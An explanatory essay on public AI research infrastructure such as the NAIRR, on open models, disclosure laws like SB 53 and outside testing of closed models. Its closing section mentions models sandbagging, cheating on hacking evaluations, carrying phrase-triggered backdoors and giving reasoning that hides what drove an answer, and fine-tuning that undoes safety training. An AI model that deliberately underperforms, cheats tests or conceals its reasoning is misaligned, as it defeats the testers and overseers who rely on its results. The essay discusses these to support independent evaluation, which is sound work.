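# What public AI research infrastructure could supply: policy transparency, outside testing, academic research and open models

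## What public AI research infrastructure is and what it is meant to supply

Public AI research infrastructure is the computing power, data, models and support staff that governments and non-profit bodies provide for AI research under public-interest rules. The United States has the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers shared computing, data and models. The United Kingdom has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a set of public supercomputers for AI. Both are small compared with the data centres that technology companies have built for their own use. Supporters want this infrastructure to supply knowledge that legislators can use, tests run by someone other than the developer, research by people outside the largest firms, and models whose inner workings anyone may study, all of which companies have little commercial reason to provide.

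### What it takes to build and study a large model

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next fragment of text, or token, across trillions of examples. After each batch of examples, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further rounds of training turn the text predictor into a system that follows instructions, writes programs or works through a problem. Training takes computing power, data and the time of experienced staff, and it produces the model's final weights.

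Computing power, or compute, is the processing power that people use to train, run or test AI models. Research facilities usually allot it in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is the use of one AI chip for one hour. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 8.4 × 10²² operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 58,000 hours to do this, and a university cluster of 64 such chips could finish in five and a half weeks. With 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the requirement rises 75-fold to about 4.4 million GPU-hours, and the same cluster would need nearly eight years. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take even more, and their developers also use compute on many trial runs that never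 become products.

Studying a finished model costs less than training one, but the expense can still be difficult for a small laboratory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a researcher needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. To find out which training choice caused a behaviour, a researcher has to pay to train several versions of a model that differ only in that choice.

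In January 2023, the NAIRR Task Force, a federal advisory group, described an "access divide" in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023). Much AI research relied on large volumes of data and computing power that were often out of reach for people outside well-resourced technology companies and universities. The companies own the biggest clusters or rent them from one another. Much of the raw text comes from the open web, but the companies keep their cleaned and licensed collections to themselves, along with the records of how people use their products. They also employ most of the engineers who have kept the largest training runs going.

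Developers differ in how much of a model they release. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its data and training code may be secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and code, and usually with intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. These differences determine what an outsider can examine. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access extends to its weights and internal computations. Both matter for third-party evaluation, in which someone other than the developer tests a model or the developer's safety claims.

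### Five reasons to build it

*Saving the National AI Research Resource & my AI policy outlook*, a November 2024 essay by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, gives five reasons for public infrastructure alongside private development. Public resources could make the techniques behind the best current systems transparent, so that policy is better informed. They could pay for third-party evaluation of closed models. They could let universities and others outside the big technology companies help understand the technology. They could let the AI economy work on longer timescales, through sustained research that leads to breakthroughs. They could also support the open-source ecosystem and its benefits. The essay appeared in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects.

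Long-term research and the open-source ecosystem are easiest to treat as one purpose because both need steady funding over several years and depend on one group being able to use the models, data and code that another has left behind.

Lambert introduced the list by saying that there are different forms of "getting things right", which depend on the timescale and the intervention. A legislative committee drafting a bill this spring needs an accurate account of how developers train models now, and a research programme that will report in 2031 is too late to help it. An outside tester wants access in the weeks around a model's release. A group that trains open models may want the same machines for years. One pool of GPU-hours cannot fully serve all of them, so whoever runs it has to decide which of Lambert's purposes comes first.

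The official aims of the NAIRR overlap only partly with his list. The Task Force proposed four goals: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. By September 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that leads the programme, had four somewhat different goals. *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), its call for bids to run the NAIRR, lists them as faster discovery, a larger AI workforce, more use of public and private resources, and progress in "AI interpretability, security, and trust". Research outside the large companies fits easily under either set. Independent testing is partly covered by the goal of trustworthy AI in both, and the Task Force did mention auditing and evaluation as fields that would gain.

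Neither includes informing policymakers. The closest is a clause in the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would write the NAIRR into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) would have the NAIRR's operator make NAIRR resources available to federal agencies and Congress so that officials can learn about AI.

The bill is also broader in scope. Lambert had language models in mind and argued that large models for weather and the hard sciences should wait until the public has insight into the core technology. The bill covers AI research and any research that uses AI, which could include almost every laboratory in the country.

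### In what sense the benefits are public

Economists use the term "public good" more narrowly than politicians do. They mean a good that is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else) and non-excludable (nobody can practically keep others from using it). Street lighting is a common example. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because a firm that cannot charge the people who benefit has little reason to provide them. This is the usual economic argument for public funding.

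Computing time is a private good in the economist's sense, even when a government provides it, because a GPU-hour used by one team is unavailable to others and the operator can refuse access. Demand exceeds supply, so someone has to ration it. The word "public" in "public AI research infrastructure" describes who pays and under what rules. The output can be public in the economist's sense, since many people can read a finding without using it up and a developer who has released a model's weights cannot in practice recall them. Even so, a licence may forbid certain uses, and anyone who wants to run the model still needs a machine.

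Each of the purposes turns rival inputs into outputs of this kind.

| Purpose | What it uses up | What can become public |
|---|---|---|
| Informing policy | Experts' time to reproduce and document current techniques, with some GPU-hours | Accounts of how present systems work, open to any legislature or agency |
| Independent testing of closed models | Evaluators' time, paid use of developers' services, secure facilities for white-box access | Test methods and results |
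| Research outside the large companies | Many small and medium grants of GPU-hours, data storage, user support | Papers, code, data sets |
| Sustained open research and open models | Long unbroken blocks of GPU-hours, data preparation, salaries over several years | Weights, training data, code and checkpoints |

Outside testing is the least certain to produce benefits that everyone can share. A tester may have good reason to withhold a result that shows how to get dangerous help out of a model, and a developer that grants white-box access can ask for confidentiality in return. Part of the benefit may then reach only the developer and a government office. Academic research also produces a benefit that is not fully shared, because it trains people, and when one organization hires a trained researcher, others cannot employ her.

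The case for publicly funding a programme depends heavily on what its users must release. If a small company receives free GPU-hours and keeps the results, the public has paid for a private good. The June 2026 text of the CREATE AI Act lets small businesses that have received federal funding use the NAIRR. Its open-source clause encourages open release but does not require it, and applies only to resources developed to administer the NAIRR. The text does not require users to publish, so whether they do depends on academic custom and the terms of any grants they hold.

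### The main kinds of programme

Shared national compute is the most familiar form. The NAIRR acts as a broker: federal agencies and companies contribute computing time, data, models and credits for commercial services, and researchers apply for them through a common portal. The British AIRR uses machines that the government paid for, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and allocates time on them through open calls. Ownership gives a government more say over who uses the machines. Brokerage is quicker to start and cheaper for the taxpayer, but the supply depends on what contributors choose to offer. The NAIRR's contributors include NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

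A government can also pay one organisation to build open models for everyone else to use. In the United States, NSF says it is giving $75 million and NVIDIA $77 million to the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, a project under Ai2. This gives one team a lot of compute, and whether the money is well spent depends on how many others use what the team releases.

Hosted services for studying models are less well known. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF funds at Northeastern University in Boston, keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. A researcher sends it a short program that reads or alters the model's internal computations partway through a run, and gets the results back. Many people can share one loaded copy, and a student with a laptop gets white-box access to a model that her department could not load. This works only for models whose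 weights are available to the host, which excludes the closed models that most people use.

Government bodies test those closed models directly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does this work. Its main asset is staff who can test a model and whom a developer will trust with early access. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee approved an AI security bill after amending it to have CAISI assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, withdrew two other amendments, one to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and one to let it hire enough technical experts for its mission.

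### How the NAIRR came about

The NAIRR began with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress directed NSF, in consultation with the White House science office, to set up a task force to study whether a national research resource was feasible and advisable. The task force's twelve members came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. They started in June 2021, held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 experts and delivered a plan in January 2023.

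The Task Force wanted a federated system in which agencies and companies would run the machines and an independent operating body would handle the portal, day-to-day management and support. The system was to have both "capacity", enough computing power for a large number of users, and "capability", enough in one place to train a demanding model, although chips in use for one would be unavailable for the other. Users would be American academics, non-profit bodies, start-ups and small businesses. An open zone would serve ordinary science, and a secure zone would handle legally protected data.

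The plan would cost $2.6 billion over its first six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would go to the resources, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years. Each round would buy equipment that lasts six years, so some of it would always be fairly new. The operating body would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million a year. Over six years, those running costs add $360 million to $420 million, which brings the total to a little over $2.6 billion.

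Congress never appropriated anything like that. But the Task Force had included the option of a pilot, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required NSF to launch one within 90 days. The pilot opened in January 2024 on existing federal machines and donated resources. About a year later, Lambert, who had used credits from the pilot, thought it was working but expected it to be gone on January 1, 2025, because the executive order funded it only to the end of 2024. He added that he would be happy to be wrong.

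He was wrong. President Trump revoked the order that month, but the pilot continued, and in July 2025 the new administration's AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre to sustain it. By then, according to NSF, the pilot had 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners, and had given resources to more than 400 research teams and educators in 48 states. A year later, Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, that the figure was about 900, across all 50 states. NSF put it at more than 800 research projects. These totals show that people want the resource, but they count a classroom the same as a laboratory and don't show how much compute each received.

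In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to establish and run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The Operations Center will build a single national portal, coordinate the contributors, support and train users, and gradually take over functions from the pilot. The award does not pay for the centre's own research projects, the hardware researchers use, or competitions to select new resources. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years.

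The job resembles that of the operating body in the 2023 plan, but the funding is $7 million a year rather than $55 million to $65 million. The $7 million leaves out what NSF still pays separate teams to run parts of the pilot. But most of the plan's budget was the $2.25 billion for machines, data and software, and the federal government has made no commitment on that scale since.

### Money and law in late 2026

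The most recent full-year budget, for fiscal 2026, gave the NAIRR $30 million, according to MacKenzie in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists the same amount for the pilot at the committee stage. The bill became law on January 23, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Task Force's plan comes to about $430 million a year, so Congress provided roughly 7 per cent of it. Researchers receive more than the appropriation provides, because they also get donated computing time and credits and the use of federal machines that have their own budgets.

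NSF's budget for fiscal 2027 is undecided. The administration's request would cut the agency's discretionary budget by 55 per cent from its 2025 level, to just under $4 billion, and its computing directorate's budget by 63 per cent, while setting aside $655 million for AI across the agency. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in mid-November that House appropriators backed a smaller cut to NSF, of 20 per cent, and Senate appropriators a modest increase. Stopgap funding runs out on December 11, and negotiators had not settled the figures when the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* came out that month.

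Congress has also not yet passed a law establishing the NAIRR. The House Science Committee first approved the CREATE AI Act in September 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, and a Senate committee sent its own version (2024) to the full Senate that December. Neither became law. In April 2026, during the next Congress, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2026), and on June 25 the House committee approved its bill 29 to 0.

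Agreement came more easily because the bill commits Congress to little. The committee's text authorises no money and takes effect only if NSF's director judges the pilot a success. It guarantees a free tier of access, but the size of that tier depends on how much Congress appropriates, and users could pay for more. Obernolte, the bill's lead sponsor, has also drafted a broader AI framework with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would put both the NAIRR and CAISI into law but, as Roll Call (2026) reported, would also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious.

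By early September, the full House had not voted on the bill after the committee vote, according to LegiScan's running record, *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Later that month, the House left Washington until after the November elections, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

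## The case for openness that informs policy

The argument for Lambert's first purpose, informing policy, starts from how technical AI law has become. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, later training that shapes how a finished model behaves. Whether this threshold identifies the riskiest models depends on how developers train them. If a new technique produced the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, a dangerous model could fall below it. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definition. To do this well, the department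 must understand current techniques, and most of the people who understand them work for the companies the law regulates.

Company laboratories used to publish much of what they learned. The three directors of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) and a colleague wrote in HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) that companies had become less open. Google DeepMind no longer published the technical details of its leading models and held some papers back for six months, while OpenAI and others preferred blog posts to peer-reviewed articles. The four had a stake in this argument because they were seeking more support for universities like their own.

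Dean Ball, a policy writer, had reached a similar view in early 2024, although he disliked most proposals to regulate AI and thought that companies should be free to keep their research secret, as Apple does with its headsets. In *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he argued that the top laboratories had already tried most of the ideas that academics were trying, often on a larger scale. Stanford had several hundred of NVIDIA's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. If companies learn how to control AI systems more precisely and tell nobody, the public cannot object to how they use that knowledge. Ball concluded that "it is crucial that public research at least keep pace".

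His evidence that academics were behind was weak, since he only called it well known in the industry and quoted a podcaster's friend at one of the laboratories. His standard is still useful because it concerns knowledge. A public laboratory could meet it without offering the best model on the market, as long as its staff knew how such models work and could explain this to a legislature.

Lambert gave an example of what happens when officials lack that knowledge. In Interconnects, he recalled a news story that made it look as though China was building weapons with American open-weight models. The model was an unstable, outdated 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. He thought officials should have asked whether the newest open models made anything possible that older ones did not. Anyone who had trained such models would have known to ask this, but he worried that uninformed regulators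 would seize on the story.

### What a fully open release discloses

In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay, one of the institute's directors, calls releasing only a model's weights "open distribution". He wants developers to also release the code, the tools, and either the training data or an account of it that outsiders can audit. Ai2, which makes the fully open Olmo models, argued in *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) that researchers need all of this to check a developer's claims about safety and reliability.

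Few developers are that open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe that a widely used definition of open source requires. Exceptions outside that group include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "completeness", which is how much of the material a developer releases, from "openness", which is whether the licences let people use it freely. Completeness usually matters more for informing policy, because an official can learn what went into a model even from data under a restrictive licence, as long as researchers may inspect the data and publish what they find.

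Access to the training data lets researchers answer the widest range of questions. A description of the mixture, with the shares of web pages, books, code and other sources, is enough to show which languages or countries the developer neglected. Questions about copyright and privacy usually require the text itself. If a model produces a paragraph that looks like part of a novel, a researcher with the full training data can search for the paragraph and find out whether it is there, how many times it appears, and which website it came from. If the search finds nothing, the model may have produced new text or learned the passage from a close variant. Without the data, the researcher can show that the output matches the novel but has to guess whether the model was trained on the passage and where it came from.

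The code shows how the developer cleaned the data and trained the model, and lets someone else change one step and repeat the process. For example, a government might consider requiring developers to remove certain texts on dangerous pathogens before training. To find out whether this works, researchers would train one model on the full data and another on the filtered data, keep everything else the same, and compare what each can do. They would also need to check how much knowledge of ordinary biology the filtered model had lost.

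Intermediate checkpoints let researchers find when in training a model changed. If the last checkpoint from the initial training can already do a dangerous task with a little prompting, the later fine-tuning only made the ability easier to use. If it cannot, fine-tuning may have created the ability. Regulators would treat these cases differently when deciding whether a company that modifies someone else's model must repeat the safety tests.

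Training logs record the hardware, duration and interruptions of a run, so an outsider can use them to estimate its energy use. At 700 watts per chip, for example, a run of 4.4 million GPU-hours would use about 3.1 million kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling and other equipment. Carbon emissions are harder to estimate because they also depend on the source of the electricity. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported that its training had used between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours, but its estimate of emissions ranged from 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A record of the whole project's cost, including failed trials, would help a legislature estimate how many organisations could afford to build a similar model and would therefore come under a rule.

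### What open training data has revealed

Governments, companies and the press often judge AI progress by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score means less if the model has already seen the questions in training, so developers remove training documents that share long strings of text with a benchmark. This filter can miss documents that reword a question and still reveal its answer.

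Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such questions in the data behind Olmo 3. They counted a training item as a "semantic duplicate" of a test question if learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the question. They converted 1 per cent of Olmo's initial training data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, into lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each piece. This took about two days on eight H100 chips, or some 400 GPU-hours. They then retrieved the training items closest to each test question and used another language model to classify which were duplicates. They checked 190 of these pairs by hand and found that the model rarely labelled an unrelated item as a duplicate but missed a fair number of real ones, so their counts are probably too low.

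Every question in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. So did 76 per cent of the questions the team took from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. The team also found that at least 49.5 per cent of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reported Olmo's results, appeared word for word in Olmo's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since corrected this mistake.

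To measure how much such duplicates raise scores, the researchers trained models on 10,000 examples. In one version of the experiment, they replaced 500 of the examples with rewritten questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. They used half of the benchmark's questions, 125 in all, and included four rewrites of each. This matched the rate in the programming data, where about 40 per cent of the 0.1 per cent of training items closest to an MBPP question were duplicates, or 4 in every 10,000 items. After ten passes through the examples, the Olmo model trained on the rewrites scored 11.4 percentage points higher on the other half of MuSR, whose questions it had not seen in any form, than the model trained without rewrites. It did no better on a separate benchmark of detective stories. The researchers concluded that the model had learned the style of one test more than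 it had learned to reason.

The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first. Olmo's answers to the detective stories were close to random guessing throughout, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement. After five passes there was no difference on the unseen MuSR questions, and part of the later gap arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent. The effect also varied by benchmark: training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one kind of rewriting lowered the score by more than 8 points. Training on rewritten MBPP tasks raised the score on a different programming benchmark from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent, which looks like real learning. The experiment measures what contamination at the tested rate can do to a score, but Olmo's published MuSR result may be sound, because the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data they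 searched.

The finding gives policymakers reason to treat a rise in one benchmark score with caution. An agency that relies on a benchmark could keep replacing the questions or ask developers to also report results from a second test of the same skill, both of which Spiesberger and colleagues recommend. They also warn against taking their work as proof that AI progress is an illusion.

The team needed Olmo's training data to search for duplicates, but its training experiments required only weights it could modify. The same distinction applies to other work that Ai2 lists. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins universities used Olmo to investigate whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it relies on. The answer matters to a court or hospital that consults a model about current rules. Researchers can use the weights alone to ask a model for its cutoff and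 test it on recent events, but they need the training documents to explain a mismatch. Another group, at the University of Texas at Austin, Northeastern and the MD Anderson Cancer Center, searched Olmo's training text to study how models reason about drug names.

Developers who open their data can be judged unfairly for it. Olmo's mistakes are public because Ai2 published the evidence, and a reader could easily conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated. Spiesberger and colleagues say this conclusion would be unfair and would give other developers a reason to stay closed.

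### What companies choose to disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose. Its latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover how the model is made, including data sources, data workers' pay, compute and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself and the company's tests of it, and 36 cover its use, including who uses it and how the company reports incidents. A company earns points for disclosing information, even if that information shows poor conduct.

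The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported, the problem the Olmo study examined.

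Releasing a model's weights did not make a company open about other things. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. The kind of customer seems to matter more. According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how their models were made. Corporate buyers may be able to insist on answers that ordinary users cannot get, but with only four companies this is a guess.

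The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the 2025 result reversed most of the previous year's gain. But the three figures are not strictly comparable. The 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and it added companies such as xAI and Alibaba. Some of the 2024 rise also came from a change of method, because the researchers began asking companies for reports, which included newly released information. Even so, several scores fell by more than the new indicators are likely to explain. Meta dropped from 60 to 31, Mistral lost 37 points and OpenAI lost 14. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, stopped publishing the compute, energy and emissions figures it had given the year before.

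### Whether findings carry over to closed models

The main objection to relying on open models is that they may be a poor guide to the systems that worry legislators. Spiesberger and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Even a model ten times that size, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about a sixteenth of the compute at which SB 53 begins to apply. Frontier developers also train on private data and use large amounts of reinforcement learning that nobody outside has seen.

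Mozilla reports that open-weight models trail closed models by about four months on average. But the developers of the strongest open-weight models do not release their training data, so a researcher can study how such a model behaves and still not know why. Lambert does not expect open models ever to catch up with closed ones, although he told Turing Post that catching up is the wrong way to frame the question.

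Some findings carry over to models whose training data is secret. Spiesberger and colleagues repeated their MuSR experiment on two such models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table shows the gain over clean training, in percentage points, from adding the rewritten questions, after ten passes.

| Model | Training data | Questions with rewrites in training | Other questions in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
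| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Public | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Secret | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Secret | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The results are close, so the effect does not seem peculiar to Ai2's way of building models. But all three models are small, and the experiment does not show whether a model with a hundred times as many parameters would respond the same way.

The same team also rebuilt the filters that Anthropic publicly reported using for Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI for GPT-4, and ran them on the duplicates from Olmo's data. Anthropic's removed 0.78 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.04 per cent of the MBPP ones, and OpenAI's removed 6.52 and 0.27 per cent. Together, all the filters the team tried caught less than 11 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates. The size of the model makes no difference to this result, because a text-matching filter works the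 same way whoever uses it. The result does assume that the companies had no better filters that they kept private.

Counts and causes found in an open model carry over to closed models much less well. The 76 per cent figure for CodeForces describes only Olmo's training data. Spiesberger and colleagues think that closed developers' data probably contains more duplicates, because it is larger and includes more machine-written paraphrases. That is reasonable, but a company with a good private filter could have fewer. Nobody can work out from Olmo how much energy went into a particular closed model, or which documents gave it a particular habit. Abilities that appear only in much larger models will not show up in a small one.

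Landay accepts part of this objection. He complains that researchers with only open weights cannot test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears, and he wants universities to build leading-edge systems of their own. His case therefore depends on funding for developers of larger open models. Small models cost less, and they can be enough to show officials what can go wrong and what to ask, which is often what officials need to know. Because of the Olmo study, a regulator can ask a company how it searched for paraphrased test questions and how many it found. I would not expect a study of an open model to supply the company's answer.

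### What disclosure laws can and cannot obtain

A law can require AI companies to disclose information about the risks of their models. Under SB 53, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must summarise the results of those assessments when they release a new frontier model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use internally. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Without disclosure, outside researchers could not learn about incidents inside a company or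 the abilities of its unreleased models, however much public compute they had.

But much of this information never reaches the public. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the omissions where they can. California exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents instead. Officials may therefore learn much that independent researchers cannot check.

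The transparency report that SB 53 requires with each new model does not have to describe the training data. According to the legislative digest published by CalMatters, a separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their data. That documentation contains much less than the data itself, so nobody can search it for a paragraph of a novel or a rewritten test question.

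The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on and keep technical documentation, including energy use, for regulators. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes these reports as a way to narrow the gap between what companies and regulators know. It adds that the European Commission's guidelines and the industry's Code of Practice are the best available accounts of what the law requires, but do not bind companies or courts. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher on their Index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The signatories disclosed about as little about their training data as other companies did.

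Some people who dislike heavier regulation support disclosure laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likewise values SB 53 because it provides information for writing better rules later. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) is more doubtful. It argues that disclosure changes conduct only when a government also sets and enforces standards, and notes that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash and nutrition labels have not ended obesity.

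Both sides assume that someone in government can interpret what companies send. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify their claims. Ball advised on the report before he moved to OpenAI. Public research can help most with verification, because it trains people outside the companies and shows them what an honest answer looks like. It can also establish causes. A statute can make a company report that it filtered its data, but measuring the filter's effect requires a comparison with a model trained without it. Companies also have to disclose only what a law's drafters thought to request, while anyone can use a published data set to investigate a new question. California has some reason to want both disclosure rules and public research,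 and SB 53 sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing facility.

California may soon require more than disclosure. On November 18, 2026, a state agency working with outside experts recommended that the state set minimum safety standards itself (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would also have to submit to independent testing while they train and develop a model and after they release it.

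## The case for independent testing of closed models

The case for independent testing begins with an ordinary conflict of interest. A company about to release a model has spent heavily on it and may have a competitor planning a release the same month. If its safety team finds a problem in the last week, the company pays for the delay. If the company releases the model without fixing the problem, much of the harm falls on other people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this puts pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early. People who have worked on a model together for months may also stop questioning their shared beliefs about it.

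Brundage and colleagues report that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. Outside testers can therefore add to what a developer already knows, though these cases do not show how often they do.

More disclosure would not remove the need for testers, because some details have to stay secret. A company that published exactly how its filters detect requests about pathogens would help people evade them. A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement can examine the filters and publish only the conclusions. Outside testing may also help careful companies. They now have trouble proving to a hospital or an insurer that their model is safer than a rival's, because a careless company can make the same claims at less expense.

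The developer's own staff will still know the model better than any outside tester, so outside testing can check their work but not replace it. The quality of that check depends partly on who pays. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who offer outside evaluators access to their service, sometimes with credits worth $1,000 or more, as the EU's Code of Practice encourages. The developer may monitor the testers and can withdraw their access. Testers often cannot verify which version of the model they have, or whether it behaves like the one the public uses.

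Public money would solve some of these problems. Testers with their own budget can run tests that the developer would rather not fund, and can run them again after publishing an unflattering result. But the developer can still monitor testers who pay for access and close their accounts. Funding also doesn't give testers the power to demand access to models, as the EU can, or legal protection for testing in good faith.

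### What each level of access allows

In January 2024, as far as the public knew, outside testers of the leading closed models had little more than black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made an early argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They also asked auditors to state what access they had, because finding no problems is stronger evidence after a thorough examination than after a superficial one.

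At minimum, a tester has the same access as the public. This is enough to prove that a fault exists, because a single reply with working instructions for an attack shows that the model can produce them. Proving that a fault is absent is much harder. If a tester sends 3,000 typical requests and gets no harmful reply, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a service that answers a million such requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. The estimate also covers only requests like those in the sample, so the test would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that one particular phrase sets off. When the service refuses a request, the tester also cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate filter.

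*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any audit needs. Such access yields evidence about the actual system, carries less risk than deeper access, and works the same way whatever the model's design. The defence holds as long as testers get the same model as the public, but Tan and colleagues say testers often cannot confirm this.

A developer can switch off the filters for testers or give them a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not learned to refuse. Testers can then measure what the model could do for someone who defeated the safeguards or stole the weights. They can also run the same test with the filters on and off to see how much protection the filters give. Results from the unprotected version do not show how the public product behaves. They may also understate the model's abilities if the model performs badly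 on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide the full text from users. A tester who can read it has a better chance of telling why a model failed or succeeded. A score alone can overstate or understate a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking abilities, and a tester who looks only at the final answer could count a cheat as a success. But the written reasoning can leave out what actually drove the answer, so harmless-looking text does not prove that the model is harmless.

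With fine-tuning access, testers can train the model further on their own examples. Safety training sometimes teaches a model to refuse without removing the underlying knowledge, and a little extra training can make that knowledge accessible again. For example, AISI found in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models that work with proteins was an effective safeguard, but did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Testers have to check that their own examples did not teach the model the dangerous skill. If fine-tuning reveals no dangerous skill, a better-chosen set of examples still might.

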